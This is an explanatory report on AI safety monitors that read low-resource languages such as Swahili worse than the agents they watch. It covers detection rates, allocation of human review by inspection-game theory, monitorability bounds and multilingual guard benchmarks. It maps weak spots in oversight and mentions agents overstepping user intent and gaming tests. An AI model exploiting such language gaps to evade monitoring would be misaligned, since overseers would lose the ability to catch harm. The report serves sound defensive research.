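# AI Monitors That Read Fewer Languages Than the Models They Watch

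## How a gap in language skill arises between monitor and model

An AI monitor is a model or a person that reads another model's text or actions and flags what looks harmful. Developers now deploy AI systems as agents that run commands, browse the web and write code through long tasks with little supervision. They use monitors because they cannot yet guarantee that these agents will behave as intended. A monitor can check text only as well as it can read it. Language models learn languages from the text their developers collect, much of it English, and two models seldom learn the same set. If the monitored model writes Swahili well and the monitor reads it poorly, the quality of the check depends on which language the monitored model is working in.

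### What happens after a flag

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a research organisation within the British government, explains in its *Technical primer* (2026) that a detection can trigger an automated safeguard or a review by a person. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) observe in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that the monitor itself is now commonly a language model. The monitor reviews the agent's actions, the agent's reasoning text (the step-by-step working a model writes before its answer), or both, with the aim of blocking an action before it does harm. Where blocking would be too drastic, a system can hold the action until a person approves it, or let it through and queue the record for someone to read later.

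Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, uses the kind of monitor that blocks actions. In its "auto mode", a classifier checks every command before it runs. According to The Decoder's *Claude Code's new Auto Mode tries to balance safety and speed*, the classifier at launch allowed local file operations and blocked riskier actions such as mass deletions, and the tool went back to asking the user after repeated blocks. After a single block, the agent usually finds a safer approach or asks the user, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*.

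OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists the layers that monitor the company's internal agents, in order: probes on the model's internal activations, a model that reviews, an agent that investigates, a further automated investigation, and a human response. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* points out that later filters can discard transcripts that an earlier stage flagged, so no person sees them. A later layer that reads Swahili badly could therefore discard a case that an earlier layer had caught. The GovAI paper also notes that Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag test transcripts but not how many of those reach human review.

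A monitor's detection rate is the share of harmful items it flags, its miss rate is the share of harmful items it doesn't flag, and its false alarm rate is the share of harmless items it flags. According to figures that Anthropic published for auto mode, repeated by the software security company Backslash Security, the classifier missed 17% of real "overeager" actions, in which the agent went beyond what the user wanted (a detection rate of 83%), and blocked 0.4% of legitimate work (the false alarm rate). These rates hold for the material on which Anthropic measured them, and benchmarks show that such rates can change a good deal with the language of the material. They tend to worsen in low-resource languages, which have little digital text to train models on. Swahili commonly counts as low-resource even though it has tens of millions of speakers.

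### Why the monitor may be the weaker reader

One reason to use a weaker model to monitor a stronger one is trust. A control protocol is a fixed procedure for limiting the harm a model could do even if its intentions are bad. Its designer has to consider whether the monitor might have bad intentions too, and a monitor is hard to trust if it is as capable as the monitored model and was trained by the same company in much the same way. The designer may therefore use a trusted model, meaning one that its developer is confident will not deliberately cause harm. Trusted models are usually weaker, and a weaker model will often handle fewer languages as well, which is an unintended side effect of choosing it for trust.

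The other reasons are money and time. A monitor that checks every action adds to the cost of each one, and if it can block actions, the agent has to wait for it. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* warned users of a small effect on token use, cost and delay. The classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, while auto mode worked with both Sonnet 4.6 and the larger Opus 4.6, so in some sessions the smaller model checked the larger one.

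Asking a person to approve each action may well be worse than using a cheap monitor. Claude Code asked users to approve each command by default, and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stopped paying close attention to what they approved. According to Backslash Security, users approved 93% of requests.

*Monitoring Monitorability*, an OpenAI paper, reports that a weak monitor watching a strong agent does better when it gets more computation to reason with, and that added computation helps more when the monitor can also see the agent's reasoning text. It is doubtful how far this applies to gaps in language skill, because reasoning can lead a model to a conclusion it first overlooked, but it cannot supply the meaning of a word that was missing from the model's training.

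Many monitors are themselves capable models. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes one frontier agent monitoring another as the typical arrangement, and *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) notes that developers often build monitors from their own internal models. The latter's proposal for outside evaluators treats a monitor's capability and trustworthiness as separate claims that need separate tests, which seems right because a choice that improves one can hurt the other. When the monitor and the monitored model are copies or close relatives, there is little or no gap in language skill between them. But both may still read Swahili worse than English, in which case monitoring is weaker in Swahili even without such a gap.

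### Three ways to get a harmless message wrong

Suppose a colleague asks an AI office assistant to delete last year's drafts. The assistant does so and reports back in Swahili: *Nimefuta faili za zamani kama ulivyoomba*, "I have deleted the old files as you asked." The message is harmless, and a good monitor would let it pass. A monitor can mishandle it in three different ways.

A monitor may not understand the text it reads. For example, it might recognise the Swahili word *faili*, which looks like "file", but not know that *nimefuta* means "I have deleted". Its verdict is then a guess. It may be right by luck when it passes a harmless message, but the same guess would miss a harmful one. *Why Do Multilingual Reasoning Gaps Emerge in Reasoning Language Models?* (2025) treats failure to understand as a distinct problem and tests whether software can detect it. One simple detector used a model's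 average confidence as the warning sign. It was tested on an open model, gpt-oss-20b, with the easier questions of a multilingual mathematics benchmark. In Swahili it scored 42.9 out of 100 on F1, a measure that combines how many failures a detector finds with how many of its alarms are correct. Random guessing scored 16.9. In German the same detector scored only 14.6. Low confidence can therefore help detect a failure to understand, but it is a rough guide.

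The second possibility is that the monitor understands every word and misjudges the harm. It translates the sentence correctly, notices that an agent has deleted files, and flags a routine clean-up as sabotage. Monitors make this mistake in English too. What matters for a language gap is whether they make it more often in some languages than in others, and a demonstration by Mukherjee, Meng and Anastasopoulos (2026), in *Lost in the Tower of Babel*, suggests that they might. They had AI agents answer exam questions in different languages and score one another's answers. Agents working in Quechua and isiZulu received substantially lower scores from nearly all the others, whatever the task. The three researchers call the pattern anecdotal and allow that poor fluency may explain part of it, so understanding and judgement remain tangled there. (Theory offers a formal way to pull the two apart.)

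The monitor may instead understand the sentence perfectly and have sound judgement, but lack information that is not in the text. Even a native speaker of Swahili couldn't tell from the message alone which files the agent deleted or whether the colleague really asked. Anthropic gives this as a limit of its own classifier, which may allow a risky action when the user's intent is ambiguous or when it lacks context about the user's environment.

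These failures need different repairs. A good translation fixes the first. The second needs better instructions or more training. The third needs the original request and a log of the deleted files, and translation does nothing for it. A fairly easy way for a developer to tell them apart is to give the same monitor a careful English translation of the message and see whether its verdict changes. If it does, the language was the problem. If it doesn't, the developer can add the request and the log and check the verdict again. Without a test like this, a developer who knows only that a monitor is less accurate in Swahili than in English can't tell whether it is misreading the messages or misjudging them.

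### Reading a language is a matter of degree

A model's ability to read Swahili is a matter of degree. The phrase *saa nne asubuhi* is literally "hour four in the morning", but it means ten o'clock because the Swahili clock starts counting around dawn. A model could know all three words and still misread the time by six hours.

Mukherjee and his colleagues studied which languages large models can handle. They distinguish between the languages a model lists when asked, those in which it can produce recognisable text, and those in which it can do useful work. They note that no major provider publishes a full list of supported languages, so they asked five models for one, using 20 differently worded English prompts. They then had each model write a sentence in every language it had listed and ran the sentences through GlotLID, a program that identifies a text's language.

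| Model | Languages listed at least once | Of these, confirmed by GlotLID | Confirmed under all 20 wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 187 | 134 | 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 187 | 140 | 33 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 183 | 134 | 1 |
| Qwen 3.5 397B | 41 | 35 | 7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 18 | 17 | 9 |

In the last column, English is the only language that Llama 4 Maverick listed under every wording of the question. A model's own list is thus a poor basis for deciding which languages to let it monitor. The list can include languages the model doesn't know and omit ones it does. GPT-5.4 listed dozens of languages that GlotLID could not confirm, yet it had no trouble with a translation prompt for Acehnese, which was missing from its confirmed list. Claude Opus 4.6 said it could not write or speak Bugis, and then translated a sentence of Bugis.

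"Confirmed" also means only that a program recognised the language of a sentence the model had written, whereas a monitor needs to read the language. Translation into English is closer to the monitor's task. On a translation test covering about 200 languages, GPT-5.4 scored 45 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 31 on a 100-point scale of overlap with a reference translation, even though the two models had listed the same number of languages.

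The models seldom declined a task, which should worry anyone building a monitor. Their instructions allowed them to say that they could not do a task, but on most tasks they went ahead more than 94% of the time, and their rates of correct work were far lower. *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* (2026) describes a similar case in systems that act on a model's answer only when its confidence is high enough. One small multilingual model met the threshold on 71–83% of requests in every language, and up to 34% of the answers it gave were wrong. A monitor that behaved the same way would return a normal-looking verdict on a Swahili message whether or not it had understood the message.

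Fluent writing in a language also doesn't show that a model can monitor text in it. *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark of grammar and translation, finds that current models are much better at producing fluent text in a language than at understanding it well enough to judge it. They tend to accept errors that an educated native speaker would catch. Judging grammar is very different from detecting harm, and the benchmark's discussion describes the concern about content moderation as less direct, but a tendency to accept text by default is a bad trait in a monitor.

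Smaller models, which are more likely to be chosen as cheap or trusted monitors, mostly read worse than larger ones. Mukherjee and colleagues found GPT-4.1 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 clearly below GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 on translation and multilingual coding. The gap grows where training text is scarce. In long pieces of writing in the languages with the fewest resources, Claude Opus 4.6 kept to the requested language 87% of the time, GPT-5.4 74%, and the very small Qwen 2.5 3B only 21%, whereas all five large models did almost perfectly in the best-resourced languages. Gemini 2.5 Flash, from the smaller group, was a marked exception, scoring 57 on translation into English, higher than GPT-5.4. A monitor's size suggests how well it reads, but a developer still has to test the particular model in the particular language.

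### Where the evidence comes from

A direct test would pair a weak monitor with a model that knows more languages and measure the monitor's detection rate in each language. Few experiments of this kind appear to have been published. *Monitoring Monitorability* pairs weak monitors with strong agents, but its reported results concern thinking time and access to reasoning text. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) addresses language directly, but only with a blunt rule that sets a model's legibility score to zero if it reasons in a language other than the prompt's, even when both languages are widely spoken. The rationale is that a monitor should flag an unexpected switch as an anomaly. According to the paper, the rule may not work for translation tasks or for models that habitually reason in one dominant language. The rule also doesn't measure how well a monitor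 reads the language the model switches to.

Most of what researchers know therefore comes from related work. They can work out in theory what follows if a monitor detects harm at different rates in different languages. Benchmarks present the same items in many languages to guard models, which developers train to label text as safe or unsafe, and to AI judges, which are general language models prompted to assess another model's output. Other experiments test remedies: training the monitor on more languages, translating text before the monitor judges it, or requiring the monitored model to use only languages the monitor can read. Engineers have experience identifying languages and converting different encodings of the same text to one standard form, and companies and public bodies have records of what happened when people did the monitoring. The benchmarks come closest to the missing experiment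 because they measure a monitor's error rates in each language, but their items are mostly short and self-contained, unlike an agent's working record.

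## What theory says about unequal detection rates

A single published detection rate for a monitor is an average over the languages in the test material. It predicts how well the monitor will do in use only if harm is spread across languages in the same way as it was in the test.

Suppose a company's agent works in three languages. The figures below are invented to keep the arithmetic easy, and they describe no real monitor.

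| Language | Share of traffic | Monitor's detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| English | 90% | 95% |
| Indonesian | 8% | 70% |
| Swahili | 2% | 20% |

Weighting each detection rate by its share of traffic gives 85.5 + 5.6 + 0.4, an average of 91.5%.

### The average depends on where the harm is

The overall detection rate should, however, weight each language by its share of harmful messages rather than its share of traffic. The two shares are equal only if a message is equally likely to be harmful in every language. If a Swahili message were ten times as likely to be harmful as an English or Indonesian one, Swahili would account for about 17% of harmful messages, and the overall detection rate would drop to 81% with no change in the monitor. If all harmful messages were in Swahili, the rate would be 20%.

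Harm and language could be related for ordinary reasons. Developers have little Swahili text for teaching the agent to behave well, so the shortage that weakens the monitor may also make the agent make mistakes more often. The company's Swahili-speaking customers might also use the agent for riskier work, such as payments. The company can't easily check whether harm differs by language, because it counts harm with the same monitor. If there were 100 harmful items in English and 100 in Swahili, the monitor would find 95 and 20, and English would account for 83% of the harm in the company's records.

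A cautious developer can instead ask what detection rate holds however the harm is distributed across languages. This assured rate is the lowest rate in any language, here 20%, because a weighted average cannot fall below its lowest component and equals it when all the weight is on that component. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) states the general result that the worst expected loss over all mixtures of a set of groups equals the loss on the worst single group.

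In their experiments, an image classifier that distinguished waterbirds from landbirds was right 97.3% of the time on average but 60.0% of the time on its worst group of images. The smallest group had 56 of the 4,795 training images. When the researchers trained the model to do well on its worst group, and also kept it from fitting its training images perfectly, worst-group accuracy rose to 84.6% and average accuracy fell to 96.6%. The method needs a group label on every training example, which is easy to supply when the groups are languages.

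The assured rate rests on two assumptions. The first is that the list of languages is complete, so the guarantee doesn't cover a message in a fourth language or one that mixes two. The second is that the detection rate within each language stays the same when the kind of harm changes, and experience in medicine suggests that it may not. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* cites a 1978 observation by Ransohoff and Feinstein that a study covering too narrow a range of patients can misrepresent how a test performs in practice. A test's sensitivity, the medical name for its detection rate, usually varies with the mix of cases. Similarly, a monitor that catches 20% of harmful Swahili messages in a test full of blatant cases may catch a smaller share of subtle ones.

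The choice of target affects which languages a developer improves and how it tests. Raising English detection from 95% to 97% adds 1.8 points to the average, while raising Swahili detection from 20% to 70% adds only 1.0 point, so a team trying to improve the average will work on English. If the team also collects 1,000 harmful test items in proportion to traffic, only 20 will be in Swahili, and an estimate from 20 items is typically off by about nine points when the true rate is 20%. Measuring the assured rate requires enough items in every language, however rare the language is.

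### Dividing a fixed amount of human review

Now suppose the company can pay people to read 2% of all traffic. They catch 90% of the harm they read, and whether they catch an item has nothing to do with whether the monitor did. Let d be the monitor's detection rate in a language and r the share of that language's messages that people read. The monitor catches d. Of the remaining 1 − d, people read a share r and catch 90% of the harm in it. The combined rate is

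d + (1 − d) × r × 0.9

If people read 2% of the text in every language, the Swahili detection rate becomes 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.02 × 0.9, or 21.4%. They spend nearly all their time on English, where the monitor has already caught most of what they could find.

A better plan starts with Swahili, the language with the lowest detection rate. Reading 69% of Swahili messages raises its detection rate to 70%, level with Indonesian, and uses 1.4% of total traffic. The company can read another 0.6% of traffic, which it has to divide so that both languages' detection rates rise together, since the lower one sets the assured rate. The budget requires 2 × r(Swahili) + 8 × r(Indonesian) = 2, and equal detection requires 0.20 + 0.72 × r(Swahili) = 0.70 + 0.27 × r(Indonesian). The solution is to read about 72% of the Swahili messages, 7% of the Indonesian and none of the English.

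| Review policy | English | Indonesian | Swahili | Average by traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 95.0% | 70.0% | 20.0% | 91.5% |
| 2% of every language | 95.1% | 70.5% | 21.4% | 91.7% |
| All Swahili, nothing else | 95.0% | 70.0% | 92.0% | 92.9% |
| 72% of Swahili, 7% of Indonesian | 95.0% | 71.9% | 71.9% | 92.7% |

The assured rate rises from about 21% to about 72% for the same amount of reading. No other division does better, because all the reading is already allocated, and more reading in one of the two languages with the lowest rates would mean less in the other. To get the same assured rate by reading an equal share of every language, people would have to read 72% of all traffic, 36 times as much. The traffic-weighted average barely changes, and is slightly higher under the policy that ignores Indonesian.

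The calculation depends on the reviewers' errors being independent of the monitor's, and they may well not be. If the reviewers don't know Swahili and rely on a poor machine translation, they will tend to miss what the monitor missed. If they caught only half of the harm that got past the monitor, the Swahili rate under the same policy would be 49%. The policy also depends on the company being able to tell which language a message is in.

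This approach also has drawbacks that the formula leaves out. Strangers would read most of what Swahili speakers write and nothing that English speakers write, which is hard to defend to the Swahili speakers. With no English review, nobody would notice if the monitor's 95% detection rate began to fall. For that reason, a company would probably want to review a small sample of English and accept a slightly lower assured rate.

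### The theory of inspection games

Setting these review rates is a small case of an inspection game. In an inspection game, an inspector with limited resources checks whether an inspectee follows rules it has an incentive to break (von Stengel, 2014, *Recursive Inspection Games*). Researchers have used these games to model arms control, tax audits, fare evasion and pollution.

In the version closest to monitoring, the inspector moves first, announcing a policy and committing to it. Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir (2002), in *Inspection games*, call this leadership. The policy can be a set of probabilities, so the company would commit to reading each Swahili message at random with probability 0.72. Conitzer (2016), in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*, explains that when one side's gain is exactly the other's loss, the best policy to commit to is the maximin policy, the one whose worst outcome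 is as good as possible. For review, this means choosing the values of r that maximise the lowest value of d + (1 − d) × r × 0.9. The two equations gave those values.

Conitzer's model requires that the inspector cannot back out and that the other side sees the policy before acting. A company may not know whether anyone has seen its policy. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2014) examines this uncertainty in models used to schedule police checkpoints at Los Angeles airport and air marshals on American flights. When the two sides' interests are exactly opposed, the same policy is best whether or not the other side can see it. The paper proves that this often remains true when interests are not exactly opposed, but it can fail when an attacker can strike several targets at once. Repeated harm also weakens the three-language guarantee, because 72% is a rate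 per item. If two harmful items occur and the catches are independent, the chance of catching both is about 52%.

Deutsch, Golany and colleagues (2013), in *Inspection Games with Local and Global Allocation Bounds*, solve a game with many sites and a limited inspection budget. When the budget is too small to remove the incentive to violate, the inspector puts enough effort into the most tempting sites to make them equally tempting, and does not inspect the rest. Applied to the invented figures, their formula gives the same 72%, 7% and 0%. The model also limits how much effort each site can absorb. Here too, the Swahili rate stops at 92% even if people read every Swahili message, because they miss a tenth of the harm they read. Raising Indonesian to 92% would bring the total reading to 8.5% of traffic. Reading more than that cannot raise the assured rate, so the company would need a better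 monitor or better reviewers.

Deutsch and colleagues also found that an inspector with more resources can end up worse off in games where the two sides' interests are not exact opposites. Extra review time cannot lower the assured rate, because the company could leave that time unused.

The formula treats each additional message read as worth the same as the last. Avenhaus and Kilgour (2004), in *Efficient distributions of arms-control inspection effort*, drop that assumption in a model with two inspectees. They find that the inspector should spread effort over both if returns diminish, but concentrate on one, chosen at random, if returns increase. Swahili review could plausibly have increasing returns at the start, because a reviewer who sees three messages a week never learns what normal ones look like. Avenhaus and Kilgour also warn that fixing the distribution of effort in advance can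 be significantly inefficient, and the rule "2% of every language" does fix it in advance.

Von Stengel, extending work by Michael Maschler from 1966, shows that an inspector who commits to a randomised schedule can get the inspectee to obey the rules for as long as any inspections remain. This result probably doesn't carry over to AI monitoring, because it depends on an inspectee who knows the schedule, dislikes being caught and acts accordingly. An agent that deletes the wrong files by mistake is not weighing penalties. The assured rate is more useful because, within its assumptions, it holds whether harm comes from intent, error or chance.

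### Two sources of a monitor's error

So far the 20% has been a given. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, provide a way to ask why a monitor does badly. Their monitor reads a prompt and the model's reasoning text, then predicts some property of the final output, for example whether a piece of code merely games its tests. They compare it with an ideal monitor, which knows exactly how the model gets from reasoning to output and exactly how to label each output. A real monitor only approximates both. Their result is

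accuracy of ideal monitor − accuracy of real monitor ≤ √(2 × (G + E))

where G is the information gap and E is the elicitation error:

G = average of KL( π(O | X, Z) ‖ q(O | X, Z) )

E = average of KL( g(Y | X, O) ‖ v(Y | X, O) )

X is the prompt, Z the reasoning text, O the output and Y the label, such as "harmful". The symbol π stands for the monitored model's real behaviour, q for the monitor's prediction of that behaviour, g for the correct labelling and v for the monitor's labelling. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how poorly one set of probabilities approximates another. It is zero when they match and grows large when the approximation assigns a low probability to something likely.

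A real monitor can be less accurate than the ideal one because it fails to infer from the reasoning what the model will do (G) or because it misjudges what the model does (E). The sum G + E determines the largest possible gap in accuracy. If the sum is 0.005, the real monitor is at most 10 percentage points less accurate. If the sum is 0.5 or more, the limit is 100 points or higher, which is of no use to a developer.

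The proof starts with a single item, where the loss in accuracy is at most the total difference between the two monitors' probabilities for each label. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, caps that difference at the square root of twice the KL divergence, and the cap still holds after averaging over items. Anwar and colleagues then take the divergence over outputs and labels together, which is exactly the sum of a part for predicting the output and a part for labelling it. Keeping only the label cannot increase the divergence, so this sum is an upper limit on the divergence for labels alone.

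A language gap enlarges the information gap. An agent might reason in Swahili that it should delete last year's drafts, then issue the delete command. A monitor that can't read the reasoning will spread its probability over many possible commands, while the agent was nearly certain to issue this one, so G is large. But the command looks the same whatever language the agent reasons in, so a monitor that can distinguish harmful deletions from harmless ones will label it correctly, and E need not change.

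Understanding and judgement are harder to separate when the output is also in Swahili, because the monitor then has to read Swahili to label it, and a misreading counts towards E. A developer should therefore measure them on outputs that the monitor can certainly read, such as commands or code.

Neither term covers missing context, since even the ideal monitor has to guess at what the text does not reveal. Anwar and colleagues show separately that reading the reasoning text improves the ideal monitor's accuracy by at most √(2 × I), where I is the mutual information between the reasoning and the label, given the prompt. Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If the reasoning text adds no evidence about harm beyond the prompt, I is zero and no monitor gains anything from reading it.

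To reduce the information gap, Anwar and colleagues suggest using a monitor that models the watched model more accurately, or training the monitor on that model's text. To reduce elicitation error, they suggest a more capable monitor, more computation or better instructions. In one of their tests, a monitor built on the open model Llama 3.1 8B wrongly flagged 53.1% of honest mathematical solutions under a prompt written for another model, but only 13.4% under a revised prompt. The text and the monitor's reading ability were the same, so the improvement came from how the monitor judged the solutions. The 13.4% figure is probably too low, because the researchers tuned the prompt on the same solutions.

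Anwar and colleagues expect elicitation error to be the larger problem with current models, because those models have little ability to conceal meaning in their reasoning. That seems reasonable where the monitor is fluent in the language of the reasoning. But if the monitor reads that language poorly, the information gap can be large even when the model conceals nothing. If the monitor uses the monitored model itself to predict outputs, G is zero by construction. This is the formal version of the point that a copy has no gap in language skill. A developer who chooses a weaker, trusted model as the monitor loses this advantage.

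Several conditions limit what the bound can tell a developer:

- Harm must depend only on the prompt and the output. Anwar and colleagues are unsure that the analysis applies when the aim is to monitor how a model computes, or a property of the model such as awareness of its situation.
- The bound concerns accuracy, which is a poor guide to detection when harm is rare. If 1% of items are harmful, a monitor that never flags anything is 99% accurate and detects nothing.
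- G and E are averages over the text that the monitored model actually produces, so they hide a rare language just as an average detection rate does. Suppose G is 1 in Swahili, zero elsewhere, and E is zero. With Swahili at 2% of the text, the average G is 0.02 and the cap is 20 points. For Swahili alone the cap exceeds 100 points.

A developer can easily fix the last problem by averaging within one language at a time, because the inequality behind the bound holds for each prompt and reasoning text separately.

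### Translation and the data processing inequality

A translation layer turns text into a language the monitor reads before the monitor sees it. It can shrink the information gap without a change of monitor, and experiments have measured by how much. Theory puts a ceiling on the benefit. Let S be a Swahili text, T its English translation and H whether the text is harmful. The data processing inequality states that

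I(T; H) ≤ I(S; H)

A translation of a Swahili text holds no more evidence about harm than the original. Someone who read Swahili perfectly could produce the translation unaided, so they could never judge harm better from the translation alone. The translation holds as much evidence as the original only if it keeps everything that bears on harm.

The inequality assumes that the translator works from the text alone. If the translator also sees the colleague's request, the English version may carry evidence from the request that the Swahili lacked. The translator's knowledge of Swahili doesn't count as such evidence, because it is the same for every message.

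A translation may add details that the original lacks. Swahili *amefuta faili* means that someone of either sex has deleted the files. An English translation usually has to specify "he" or "she", so a monitor that treats the pronoun as a clue is relying on the translator's guess. A translation may also lose information, which is more serious. If a translator renders *saa nne asubuhi*, which means ten in the morning, as "four in the morning", a monitor looking for activity at odd hours will raise a false alarm, and nothing in the English sentence will reveal the mistake.

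Why, then, does translation help at all? Mutual information measures what a reader with unlimited ability could extract, and real monitors are limited. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define a measure that takes the reader into account. Fix a family V of prediction rules that the reader is able to use. Find the best score that any rule in V achieves when it predicts H without seeing the text, then the best score when it sees the text. The usable information is the improvement:

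I_V(S → H) = H_V(H) − H_V(H | S)

Here H_V is the uncertainty that remains under the best rule in V. The measure becomes ordinary mutual information if there is no limit on the rules, but processing can increase the measure when the rules are limited. Xu and colleagues give the example of an intercepted message in cipher, which holds as much information as the plain text, although a human reader can use almost none of it until someone decrypts the message. *Data Checklist* (2024) makes the same point about any transformation of a model's input, which creates no new information but can make existing information more usable.

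A hypothetical example shows how the two results fit together. Half of a set of Swahili messages are harmful, so a reader starts with one bit of uncertainty about each. A monitor that can't read Swahili gets no usable information from the originals. Given translations, it assigns 90% probability to one answer each time and is right 90% of the time, which yields 0.53 bits per message. A fluent reader of the originals who assigns 95% probability and is right 95% of the time gets 0.71 bits. Translation raises the monitor's usable information from zero to 0.53 bits without violating the data processing inequality, because the originals already contained at least 0.71 bits.

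Usable information measures what the best rule in the family can extract, so a particular monitor with poorly written instructions may extract less. It is also an average over messages, so it should be measured separately for each language. Unlike mutual information, which is hard to estimate for complex data, it can be estimated from samples with guarantees on the accuracy, provided the family of rules is not too complex.

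The theory also supports giving the monitor both the original and the translation. The pair contains all the evidence in the original, and a monitor that can ignore text it cannot read should do no worse than with the translation alone. Only testing can show whether real monitors do ignore such text.

If translation raised Swahili detection from 20% to 70% in the three-language example, the assured rate would reach 70% without human review, close to the 72% that targeted review achieved. If people still reviewed 2% of traffic, they could read a fifth of the Swahili and a fifth of the Indonesian, which would raise the assured rate to about 75%. Swahili and Indonesian would then limit the rate equally.

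## Measured accuracy of AI monitors in different languages

The three-language example used invented detection rates, but researchers have measured error rates for guard models and AI judges. These monitors usually work best in English. Their loss of accuracy in other languages ranges from almost nothing to a near-total failure to detect harm, depending on the monitor and the language. In widely used languages, the subtlety of the harm can affect accuracy more than the monitor or the language does.

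### Larger and smaller models outside English

Developers publish little about how well their models work in each language. Caciolai, Huguet Cabot and colleagues (2026), in *OMNILINGUALGAIA2*, note that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.4, which reports the model's abilities and risks, has no multilingual results. When developers test leading agents in languages other than English, they mostly ask single questions about general knowledge.

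Caciolai and colleagues at Meta built a more demanding benchmark. An agent controls a simulated phone with email, a calendar and other apps, and must carry out requests such as saving 13 flats and emailing the broker their average price. The researchers machine-translated the requests and the phone's contents into ten languages. They gave seven agents about 640 tasks in each language and counted a task as solved if any of three attempts succeeded.

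All seven agents did worse outside English, by 8.8 to 18.4 percentage points on average. Japanese and Hindi were among the hardest languages. The table shows four of the agents.

| Agent | English | Average of ten other languages | Hindi | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 82.7% | 73.6% | 72.6% | 69.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.4% | 58.5% | 55.9% | 51.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.2% | 53.4% | 50.1% | 49.4% |
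| Gemma 4 31B | 63.3% | 51.4% | 42.2% | 42.2% |

The last two models are both from Google. Gemini 3.1 Pro is a frontier model, while Gemma 4 31B is a small open model that a developer might choose as a cheap monitor. Gemma did slightly better than Gemini in English but seven or eight points worse in Hindi and Japanese. A developer who compared them only in English would see no reason to pay for Gemini.

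A second comparison, within one model family, is less clear-cut. Caciolai and colleagues tested four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 and found that the gap between English and the other languages grew with size, from 8.1 points for the smallest model to 12.7 for the largest. But the smallest model did badly in every language. Judging by the published averages, it solved about 18% of tasks in English and 10% in other languages, while the largest solved about 32% and 19%. The largest model therefore kept slightly more of its English ability in other languages (60% against 55%), and its lead over the smallest was if anything bigger in English. Small models clearly do worse, but these results don't show that being small always hurts more in other languages than in English.

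The benchmark also exaggerates the gap somewhat. The researchers attributed 55% of Claude's extra failures outside English to the agent, 35% to faulty translation of the task and 10% to the software that marked the answers. Five human annotators checked 140 of these attributions and agreed with 128.

### Ten African languages

Doing a task in a language and checking someone else's work in it are different skills. *UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI monitors check work in ten African languages. The monitors read a short list of rules and a conversation between a user and an AI assistant, then decided whether the assistant had broken a rule.

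The conversations were based on questions that 155 health workers, lawyers, religious leaders and other experts wrote in six African countries. One question was whether a young Nigerian should become a pastor, given that pastors are said to be rich. GPT-5 turned each question into five to eight rules for an assistant in that country, such as never presenting the ministry as a quick route to wealth. Two other models wrote a conversation in which the assistant followed the rules and one in which it broke some of them, often subtly. In the pastor example, the assistant mentions in passing that starting a ministry can be lucrative. Google Translate produced the African-language versions, and 2,307 test conversations in those languages passed a quality filter, alongside 2,449 in English.

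The researchers compared eight guard models and seven general models on F1, a score out of 100 that combines how much a monitor detects with how often its alarms are correct. They tested each monitor with the rules and conversation both in English, with English rules and a conversation in an African language, and with both in the African language. Ten of the fifteen monitors appear below.

| Monitor | All English | English rules, African-language conversation | Both in African language |
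|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 8B | 98.0 | 68.7 | 71.8 |
| Qwen 32B | 98.6 | 80.9 | 73.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.2 | 77.3 | 69.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98.5 | 87.6 | 76.5 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 97.3 | 84.9 | 78.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 120B | 95.1 | 81.5 | 52.0 |
| CultureGuard 8B | 86.8 | 69.9 | 67.0 |
| PolyGuard 7B | 58.3 | 60.5 | 60.9 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 50.2 | 44.5 | 37.6 |
| NeMoGuard 8B | 36.9 | 1.8 | 1.4 |

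The first four rows are probably the best published evidence on what a developer risks by choosing a small monitor. In English, the two Qwen models are half a point apart and the two Llama models about two points, so a developer who tested only in English would see little difference between the sizes. When the conversation is in an African language and the rules stay in English, the smaller Qwen is 12 points behind the larger one, and the smaller Llama is 10 points behind.

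Larger models are not always more accurate monitors. The 120-billion-parameter gpt-oss-safeguard, an OpenAI model that judges text against rules the user supplies, did far worse than the 20-billion-parameter version when everything was in an African language. Abdullahi and colleagues suggest that heavy safety training tied the larger model too closely to English patterns. That can't be the whole explanation, because the ordinary gpt-oss 120B, without the extra safety training, also scored lower than the ordinary 20B (64.6 against 75.4).

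In the last column, several monitors score no better than a monitor that flagged every conversation would. Each question produced one conversation that follows the rules and one that breaks them, so flagging everything would catch all the violations, and about half of the flags would be correct. This would give an F1 of about 67. CultureGuard matches that score, while PolyGuard and the larger gpt-oss-safeguard fall below it. NeMoGuard's score of 1.4 means that it caught almost none of the violations.

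Swahili was the easiest of the individual languages. With English rules, a selection of the models misclassified an average of 19% of conversations in Swahili and 41% in Ewe, a language of Ghana and Togo. When the rules were also translated, the error rate was 24% in Swahili, 32% in Zulu, 42% in Luganda and 44% in Nyanja. Random guessing would give an error rate of about 50%. Because error rates vary so widely among low-resource languages, a developer who tests a monitor in Swahili learns little about its accuracy in Ewe.

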